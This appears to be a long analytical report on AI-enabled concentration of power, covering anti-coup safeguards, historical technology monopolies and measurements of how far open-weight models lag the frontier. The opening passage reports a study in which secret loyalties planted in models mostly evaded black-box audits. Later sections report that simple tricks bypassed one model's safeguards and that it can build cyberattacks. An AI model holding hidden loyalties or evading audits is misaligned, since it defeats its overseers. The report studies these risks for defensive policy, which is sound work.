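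Nobody has tested most of these ideas against a real attempt to take power. The best experimental evidence is on detecting hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers planted such loyalties in test models of three sizes and checked whether auditors could find them by questioning the models. The auditors did better when they knew whom the model secretly served, but still usually failed. Monitoring the training data reliably revealed the samples that had created the loyalties.

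This supports the report's recommendation that auditors have access to training data and the inside of the model. But the loyalties in the experiment were narrow, and a company's head might be able to hide or alter the data. Monitoring would protect against that person only if someone independent did it. The report also recommends security measures that even senior executives can't override, such as requiring several people to approve changes. These precautions are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that they would stop an executive whose staff were mostly AI.

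Companies already train AI to refuse harmful requests, though according to the report, determined users can still get round this. Requests that would help a coup may also look innocent. For example, both plotters and ordinary campaigns need political advice. Reviewing records of many conversations might reveal a pattern that no single request would.

The case for contracts is mostly theoretical. On paper, a government can't change a contract's terms alone, so it would need the company's agreement to remove a safeguard. But a government has other ways to pressure a company, as Anthropic found when export controls forced it to switch off Fable 5. That order didn't make the model do anything for the government, so it is weak evidence that a company would give in to a demand for obedient soldiers.

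The report also advises against putting all frontier AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because nobody outside the project would have good enough AI to check its work. It acknowledges that a single project might be easier to protect from theft and could reduce the pressure to race. Davidson later told Filan that a very well-designed single project might even be safer than the existing arrangement, because companies now face so few checks, but that several regulated projects would probably be better still.

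A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards first. The paper argues that they would still help, because many people who might take power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't know which of them would gain control also have a reason to agree on limits in advance. Research on oil gives some support to acting early, since the countries that avoided the resource curse mostly had good institutions before the oil money arrived.

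The report's safeguards are designed for democracies. Davidson thinks there is a very large risk that AI will make one leader's power permanent in countries like China and Russia, because their leaders already control so much. He sometimes finds it hard to see what could prevent this, though other powerful people in those countries might recognise the danger in time and resist. Democracies could refuse to sell these countries the best AI, but Davidson expects this would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop its own and could sell it to other autocracies.

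## Historical comparison: atomic weapons, British industry and the first electronic computers

Governments have tried before to keep important technologies from their rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and Britain spent more than a century trying to stop its machines and skilled workers from going abroad. Britain also hid its first electronic computer for thirty years, while the Americans gave away the design that everyone ended up using.

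We can't estimate from a few famous cases how likely an AI leader is to keep its lead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, look for lessons about AI in the early attempts to control atomic energy, but warn that this history amounts to a single observation and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. We can still learn from these cases how the secrets got out and whether the owners got what they wanted while their lead lasted.

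### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Most American planners were surprised, although two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty years. He was counting on a uranium shortage, because the United States and Britain had been quietly buying up the best ore they could find and he believed the Soviet Union had very little. But the Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe its army had occupied.

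Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but probably less than people often assume. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If so, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly to five or six years.

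The American government also published a lot itself. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had supported publication, partly to define what scientists could say in public, and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the first edition mentioned an unexpected problem that had disrupted the reactors making plutonium. Groves had this removed from the second edition, and the Soviet government noticed the deletion by comparing the two.

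Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics of the atomic bomb was already public and that a country mainly needed money, factories and engineers to build one. Much of the American public nevertheless believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone who learned it build a bomb. The most useful secret was probably that a bomb could work at all, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that to everyone.

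For most of the four years, the United States had few bombs to use as a threat. The Department of Energy (1993) counts 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, by the environmental group NRDC, are higher but also show most of the growth at the end. Early in 1947, the bombs existed only as parts and none was ready to use.

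James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped at first that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. By the end of 1945 he saw that it wasn't helping and turned to proposals for sharing control. During the American monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Holloway concludes that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look frightened. The bomb may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but historians don't know whether Stalin would otherwise have made one.

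This is perhaps the closest any modern country has come to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever made, and *The World Economy* (Maddison, 2001) estimates that its economy in 1950 was nearly three times the size of the Soviet Union's. Some people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

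The American government never tried this, and its military position was weaker than the word "monopoly" implies. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The monopoly ended three months later. The United States had taken about as long to build a large arsenal as the Soviet Union took to copy the bomb. The Americans had far more bombs for years afterwards, but even a few Soviet ones made war much more dangerous for them and their allies.

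Atomic weapons then spread slowly. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and only nine countries have them today. A determined great power caught up with the United States in four years, but most countries never did. Many could have built a bomb and chose not to, so technical difficulty only partly explains the slow spread.

### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States proposed to hand its monopoly on atomic weapons to an international body. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the State Department largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants, argued that inspections alone wouldn't work, because a country with its own reactors and uranium mines could cheat too easily. It proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still have nuclear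 power stations, using fuel from the agency.

The agency would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would be far ahead. This was a clever safeguard, but other parts of the plan were weaker. It relied on treating reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists doubted at the time that this would work, and it never did. The plan also left unclear whether the UN would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

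The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946, telling delegates to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could block it. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets while the United States had given up almost nothing and could still withdraw.

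Five days later the Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed first and trusted the Soviet Union not to build any. The American plan had likewise put most of the early risk on the Soviet Union.

Baruch treated the veto as the main dispute, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could already respond however they liked, including by going to war, without a UN vote. By then, Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it.

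Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the failure. The two governments already distrusted each other and were in conflict around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The original report might well have failed too, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to accept an agreement that leaves it behind. Even if the United States had handed over every bomb, its scientists would still have known how to make more, while Soviet scientists would not.

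The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 with much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The small number of nuclear states today gives that view some support, though American security guarantees also persuaded several countries that they didn't need a bomb.

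### Britain's bans on machines and emigration

Britain first banned skilled workers from taking their trades abroad in 1719, and later banned the export of many kinds of machinery. The French government kept recruiting British workers, and one of its best agents was John Holker, a Manchester-born Catholic. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he spent decades collecting samples and tools and enticing English workers to France. Parliament responded with more laws. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes France bringing in key workers and machines throughout the eighteenth century despite the 1719 Act.

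People could also emigrate with knowledge of the technology. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States and built spinning machinery in Rhode Island from memory. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on the historian David Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading even heavy machinery at major ports, with insurance in case customs officers caught them.

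Many British manufacturers disliked the bans too. Some wanted to sell machines abroad, and some feared that other countries would work harder to develop their own, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the remaining bans on exporting machinery in 1843.

New machines often spread slowly for reasons unrelated to the law. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that buying a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once, returned 38% a year in England, where wages were high, but only 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India (reported in Crafts 2014, *Industrialization*). As in Latham-Proença's model of AI, employers had less reason to replace workers whose wages were low.

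The export bans may have had some effect. A spinning jenny cost much more in France than in England, and Crafts calculates that at the English price it would have returned 24% a year even with French wages. If the ban contributed to the higher price, it could have slowed French industry without keeping anything secret. Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, likewise explains the timing of the transfer to Philadelphia by a mixture of market forces, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to help or hinder it.

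Britain kept much of its lead in cotton long after the technology had spread almost completely. Lancashire had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in both 1850 and 1903. Early in the twentieth century, its mills competed successfully while paying wages six times those in Japan and nine times those in China. Crafts attributes this to having suppliers, experienced workers and merchants close together, which was much harder to copy than a machine.

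### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

Davidson's suggestion that the United States could come to produce most of the world's output relies on the claim, in Forethought's article, that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. In Maddison's figures, the United Kingdom's share rose only threefold, from 2.9% in 1700 to 9.1% in 1870. The rise is eightfold only if measured from 1500, when the share was 1.1% and the industrial revolution was more than two centuries away.

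| Britain's share of | Start | Early 19th century | Highest figure | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output (Maddison) | 2.9% (1700) | 5.2% (1820) | 9.1% (1870) | 8.3% |
| World industrial production (Crafts) | 1.9% (1750) | 9.5% (1830) | 22.9% (1880) | 13.6% |

Britain's share of industrial production rose much more, by a factor of twelve between 1750 and 1880. But industry was only part of the economy, and Davidson's argument is about all output. The early numbers in both rows are rough, and Maddison had to guess at much of the world before 1820, but only a very large error would change a factor of three to a factor of eight.

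The correction matters to the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its economy is one third the size of everyone else's combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, the American share would be about 73%, which is presumably how Davidson arrives at roughly 70%. If it rose threefold, the share would be exactly half, which is the threshold for outgrowing everyone else. AI might change the world economy much more than steam and cotton did, but the British case isn't evidence that it would.

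Britain nevertheless came to rule a large part of the world with less than a tenth of world output, so a country doesn't need half of that output to gain such power. In 1870 it ruled India, whose economy was about a third larger than its own on Maddison's figures. The conquest began before industrialisation had done much for the British economy, so the new machines can't explain all of it.

Other countries shared in the economic gains. Overcoming Bias' *Britain Was Too Small* argues that Western Europe as a whole pulled ahead and that Britain gained little relative to its neighbours. That seems too strong for the early decades, when Britain's share of industrial production was growing much faster than theirs, but it fits the longer period better. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* reports that American industrial workers were already 50% more productive than British ones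 in 1870 and twice as productive by the First World War. By the start of the twentieth century the United States also had the highest income per person, according to *British Economic Growth and Development*, so Britain's lead had lasted roughly a century.

### Colossus and ENIAC

Early in 1944, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England began using Colossus, an electronic machine that the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers had built to help break the cipher of the German high command. They had ten of the machines by the end of the war. Colossus could do only a narrow range of tasks, but it was the first large electronic digital computer to work, and it did so almost two years before its American counterpart.

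Britain used the lead to read German messages, and had to keep this secret because the Germans would have changed the cipher if they had found out. After the war the government had most of the machines taken apart and kept them secret until the 1970s. Flowers burned his plans. When he later asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine, he was not allowed to say that he had already built one, and the bank refused because it didn't believe such a machine could work.

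British computing still benefited from Colossus despite the secrecy, because some of the people who knew about it went on to build other computers. Max Newman, who had run the section that used it, started a computing laboratory in Manchester. He couldn't tell his colleagues about the machine, but he knew that thousands of electronic valves could work together reliably, which many engineers doubted.

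ENIAC, built at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School for the US Army, was more flexible than Colossus, but its operators had to set switches and move cables to give it a new task. Its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, were already planning a successor that would store its instructions in memory, so that a new task would require only new instructions. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had joined the discussions, wrote up the design in a 101-page draft. Herman Goldstine, an army officer on the project, sent out copies with only von Neumann's name on them, which made the design public and infuriated Eckert and Mauchly.

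The Moore School then taught the design to others in a course of lectures in the summer of 1946. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended the last two weeks and went home to build a computer. A small machine in Manchester ran its first program in June 1948, and Cambridge's was running by May 1949. The American machine that von Neumann had described didn't start regular work until about 1951. The followers finished before the originators partly because Eckert and Mauchly had left the Moore School in a quarrel over patents.

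They gained little from their patent either. They applied for one on ENIAC in 1947 and sold their struggling company to the office-equipment maker Remington Rand in 1950. The patent office granted the patent in 1964, and its new owner, Sperry Rand, demanded royalties from other computer makers. In 1973 a federal judge ruled it invalid because the inventors had put ENIAC to use too long before applying, von Neumann's draft counted as a publication, and some of the basic ideas came from an earlier machine by the physicist John Atanasoff. By then IBM, which had invented neither machine, had dominated the industry for more than fifteen years.

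The United States still benefited greatly as a country, and its companies led the world in computers for decades, even though anyone could read the basic design. They had a large home market, plenty of engineers, and a government that bought many of the early machines. Britain fell behind even though it had computers running earlier, so secrecy about Colossus can't be the main explanation.

### What happened when AT&T had to share

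The American telephone company AT&T, also known as the Bell System, owned one of the world's best research laboratories, which had invented the transistor in 1947. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. An earlier version of the study estimates that the settlement increased the number of inventions building on Bell's patents by 17%, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies.

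The increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T still ran most of the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing arm. A small company could now use Bell's patents to design a better telephone exchange, but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Free access to an invention does little for competitors if its owner still controls something else they need.

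### Inventing first or adopting widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people who study the rise and fall of great powers pay too much attention to who invents things first. According to the Elliott School's summary of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he asks instead why some countries were better at adopting new technologies throughout their economies. In the interview *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding credits Britain's early lead mainly to the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanisation rather than to the fast-growing cotton industry.

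Crafts' figures on steam power fit this fairly well. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and only a long series of small improvements changed that.

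The American cases fit too. The United States overtook Britain using many technologies that others had invented. Ding argues that Germany was ahead in chemistry at the time, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through more of its industries. In the 1980s Japan seemed to be ahead in electronics, but the United States again did better by using computers more widely.

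These cases are few, though, and invention and adoption are hard to separate. British firms adopted British machines early partly because the inventors and mechanics lived nearby. Cotton also gave Britain a large share of world trade, even if it explains less of the growth in productivity. And the atomic bomb changed the balance of power without nuclear technology being adopted throughout the economy, since it did so before the first commercial nuclear power station opened.

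If AI resembles steam or electricity, Ding's view suggests that a country with the second-best models could still end up ahead by using them better. Sytsma's simulation leaves out this possibility. Ding's argument is weaker if AI speeds up its own development. The most important user of a new model might then be the company that made it, which could use it to develop the next one without seeking permission, retraining staff or building factories. A lead in invention could grow large before ordinary firms had finished adopting the previous model.

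### How AI differs

Governments controlled atomic technology from the start, and at first it had almost no commercial use. Private companies develop most AI and want to sell it, which gives them a reason to spread it. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that detecting a nuclear test or monitoring uranium is easier than checking what another country is doing with AI, so an agreement like the Baruch Plan would be harder to enforce. AI has also had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to convince governments that they need such an agreement.

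A lead in AI could also have a very different value from a lead in nuclear weapons. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, so a follower can catch up in the way that matters most with a much smaller arsenal. AI has no obvious point after which further progress adds little. A leading AI developer also wouldn't need four years to expand from its first system, because it could run as many copies as its chips allowed on the first day.

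An AI leader would also face rivals with nuclear weapons, unlike the United States during its atomic monopoly. In the discussion of Forethought's article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment notes that the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Growing richer wouldn't let the leader dominate such rivals unless it also found a way to stop their missiles.

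British machinery was hard to keep in the country because many people understood it and a good workshop could copy it. Controls on the most advanced AI chips could work better than the bans on machinery did, because only a few factories in the world can make these chips and modern governments are much better at enforcing export controls than the British customs service was. But Slater had to rebuild the machines from memory, while a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product, including skills that its makers may not understand.

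Nearly all the leaks in these cases also went through people, such as Fuchs, Slater and the workers Holker recruited. An AI leader might lose fewer secrets this way if, as Bostrom suggested, AI did most of the work.

The early history of computers is encouraging about openness, but published designs were easier to use in 1949, when a university could build one of the world's best computers. Today, even if someone published complete instructions for building a frontier model, only a handful of organisations could afford to follow them. Secrecy might also be more profitable than it was with Colossus, which had no commercial use for Britain while it stayed secret. A company could keep a very capable AI to itself and still use it to trade, design products or do research.

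AI companies also protect their lead mainly by keeping their methods and weights secret. A patent has to describe the invention, so the 1956 decree only had to give other companies the right to use what they could already read about. To get the same effect in AI, a court would have to make a company reveal its methods or hand over its weights.

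## Measurements of how quickly AI capabilities spread

Researchers can measure how far some released AI models lag behind others by giving them the same tests and comparing the dates on which they first reached a given score. Most of these measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Because anyone with the necessary chips can run an open-weight model, the lag is a reasonable measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread. It is also a rough measure of how far China is behind the United States, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and nearly all the best closed ones are American.

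### Turning test scores into months

No single test can track models for long. Once every good model gets nearly all the questions right, the test no longer separates them, while a test hard enough for today's models would have given every model of 2023 a score near zero. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. A statistical procedure picks the values that best fit all the known scores at once. In the usual form of such models, the expected score is:

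score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model whose capability is 8 points above the test's difficulty should score 83%. Two models scored on different tests can be placed on the same scale if enough other models were tested on both.

The next step is to find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out five months earlier, so on a simple comparison Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamplings of the test results. It counts a follower as level with an older model if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the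 recalculations. Epoch repeats this for every day in a period and averages the results.

The average for January to May 2026 was four months. The lenient 5% rule shortens this average, which would be six months if a follower had to have the higher score.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of 3.5 months, which it rounded down to three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew. The earlier one covers nearly three years, including a point in 2024 when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model. The later one covers only five months, uses a somewhat different method and lies well inside the earlier confidence interval.

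The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka, who uses a different index, finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. Neither it nor the model it matched had changed, but a follower's lag grows by one day every day until it releases something better. A company that released a model every six months, and was 64 days behind at each release, would be about five months behind on average.

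### Why some tests show longer lags

Estimates of how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, was behind the American models depended heavily on the index used. On the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind. On Epoch's index, using a provisional score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Artificial Analysis gave more than half the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and Kimi K3 was very good at programming. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

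The measured gap depends even more on whether developers can see the questions. Across 17 tests, open-weight models in 2026 were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public ones. These figures measure the time between a closed model first reaching a score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model reaching the same score. Developers of open-weight models probably train harder for the public tests, either deliberately or because the questions get into their training data. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make its own estimate of the gap too low.

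The private figures could be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work less well than the originals. OpenAI has also had access to some of FrontierMath, which might have raised closed models' scores. Still, the private tests are probably the better guide to ordinary work, since customers' problems don't appear on public tests.

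Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity, where an extra month gives defenders time to fix flaws. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, but similar overall to a model from December 2025.

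In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry and the British institute used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap grew over the summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a seven-month lag on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

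| Published | Subject of the tests | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | 3 months | Raschka |

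A developer's AI models can become dangerous before they match the leader's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their tests. GLM-5.3 still scored well below the newer Mythos 5 at turning known flaws into working attacks, 54% against 78%, according to Z.ai's own results, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. For a hospital with outdated software, it may matter more that attackers can download GLM-5.3 than that a better model exists.

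The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking tasks by how long they take a person. By this measure, the length of task that the best models can do has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind, so the best closed model could do tasks roughly twice as long as open-weight models could.

### How followers catch up

Open-weight models are catching up with closed models in fewer months than they used to. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. Open-weight models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model that reasoned at length before answering. They took only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began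 the era of AI agents. The comparison has only three cases, and the choice of model affects the result. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and stayed ahead for six months.

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the average time between frontier releases also fell, from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Followers took a little over two of these intervals to catch up in the first two eras and nearly three in the third. The lead has therefore shrunk in months but not in releases. Kokotajlo's first argument failed because of a similar difference, between time and ideas.

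The best-known case of fast copying is DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model 130 days later, by Raschka's count. The release caused technology shares to fall sharply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an estimate that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, however, DeepSeek didn't match o1-preview until it updated R1 in May 2025. They also say nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work.

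People do use the Chinese models of 2026 for such work. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This ranking exaggerates their popularity, since most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. But the Chinese models are cheap, and most office work doesn't need the best model. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI found that Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12.

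Followers can learn from what leaders publish and from people who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But ideas and people move in both directions. Leaders can read followers' papers and study their open-weight models, and they can usually pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

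Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. The follower sends the stronger model many problems, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek used R1 to train some smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba in this way. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, then scored 72.6% on problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%. Distillation doesn't need very much text. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

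Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot credits Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's design. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Followers still have to train their models by trial and error on long tasks, because copied answers can't fully replace that training.

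Cheaper training and more efficient models also help capabilities spread. In 2025, models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before, according to Epoch AI. But training time limits how fast anyone can follow by honest means. A company that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own.

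### What slows followers down

Epoch AI considers compute the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a shortage slows the search for new methods as well as training the final model. Followers can't avoid this problem just by copying, since MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

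The shortage may be getting worse. On 19 November 2026 the United States began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model that month, but people familiar with the matter told reporters that it might be delayed until early 2027 or later, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. The Business Times also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

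If a company is 64 days behind at each release, doubling the time between releases from six months to a year raises its average lag from about five months to eight. A recent estimate in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind therefore seems plausible. But it is a forecast, and another developer could release a good model while Moonshot was waiting. Moonshot is also trying to rent computers in Europe, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips.

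Leading developers can slow copying by hiding their models' reasoning or by selling their best models only to selected customers. They can also keep a model to themselves, so followers can't distil it.

### What released models don't show

Nearly all these measurements count from a model's release, but its developer may already have been using it for months. Delays between training and release are not new. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

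The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's chosen index on 4 November 2026, 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. But scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, and Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. Counting from that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 253 days behind. The February version may have been slightly less capable than the one Anthropic later tested, so the true lag could be shorter.

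Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and might look less far behind if outsiders could test them. But scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, perhaps by a month, so comparing release dates would still make the gap look too small. The error also grows whenever a leader withholds a model, since a follower could then appear to be closing the gap only because the leader had stopped releasing its best work.

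### AI that speeds up its makers' research

In April 2026, Epoch AI thought leading companies benefited from using their best models in their own research, perhaps noticeably but not decisively. It expected this to change within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

AI can help AI research, for example, by writing better kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. Better kernels make the many experiments researchers run to test new ideas faster and cheaper. But in July 2026 scaling01 put Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 on a test of kernel writing, so developers behind the leader can get this benefit too.

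If AI did a quarter of a leader's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go a third faster. The real gain could be smaller, because people would have to check the AI's work and experiments would still need chips. It could also be larger, because researchers could try ideas they had never had time for.

Even a gain of this size would matter if followers didn't share it. The leader would do 16 months' worth of research each year, and its lead would grow by four months a year unless followers copied more of its research. The important quantity is therefore how much better the leader's internal AI is at research than any AI its rivals can get, and no public test measures that.

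### How to recognise a lasting gap

One long lag wouldn't show that the leaders would stay ahead, because Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap widens when a leader makes an important discovery and narrows as others work out how to replicate it. Better evidence would be several generations of open-weight models that each took longer than the last to match earlier closed models, especially on private tests.

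The usual measurements would be slow to detect this, because they compare today's best open-weight model with closed models that it has already matched, and leave out the newer ones that it hasn't. In July 2026, scaling01 instead extended the trend in Chinese models to estimate when one would reach Mythos Preview's level on Epoch's index. The estimate was March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. If no Chinese model had reached that level by the summer of 2027, it would be a sign that the leaders were pulling away. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success against Fable 5 suggests that the wait could be shorter, although that comparison used a different index.

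The cause of a longer lag would also matter. If followers were short of chips, a change in export rules or a new Chinese factory could help them catch up. If the leader was using its AI to speed up its research, the gap would be more likely to keep growing. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know how much compute each company used and when its employees first had access to each model, but companies rarely disclose this information.

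Theft would be even harder to detect, because a government that stole a model's weights would have little reason to publish them or let anyone test its copy. The measured lag would stay at several months even though the government had caught up immediately.

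## Records of who owns the chips, the companies and the profits

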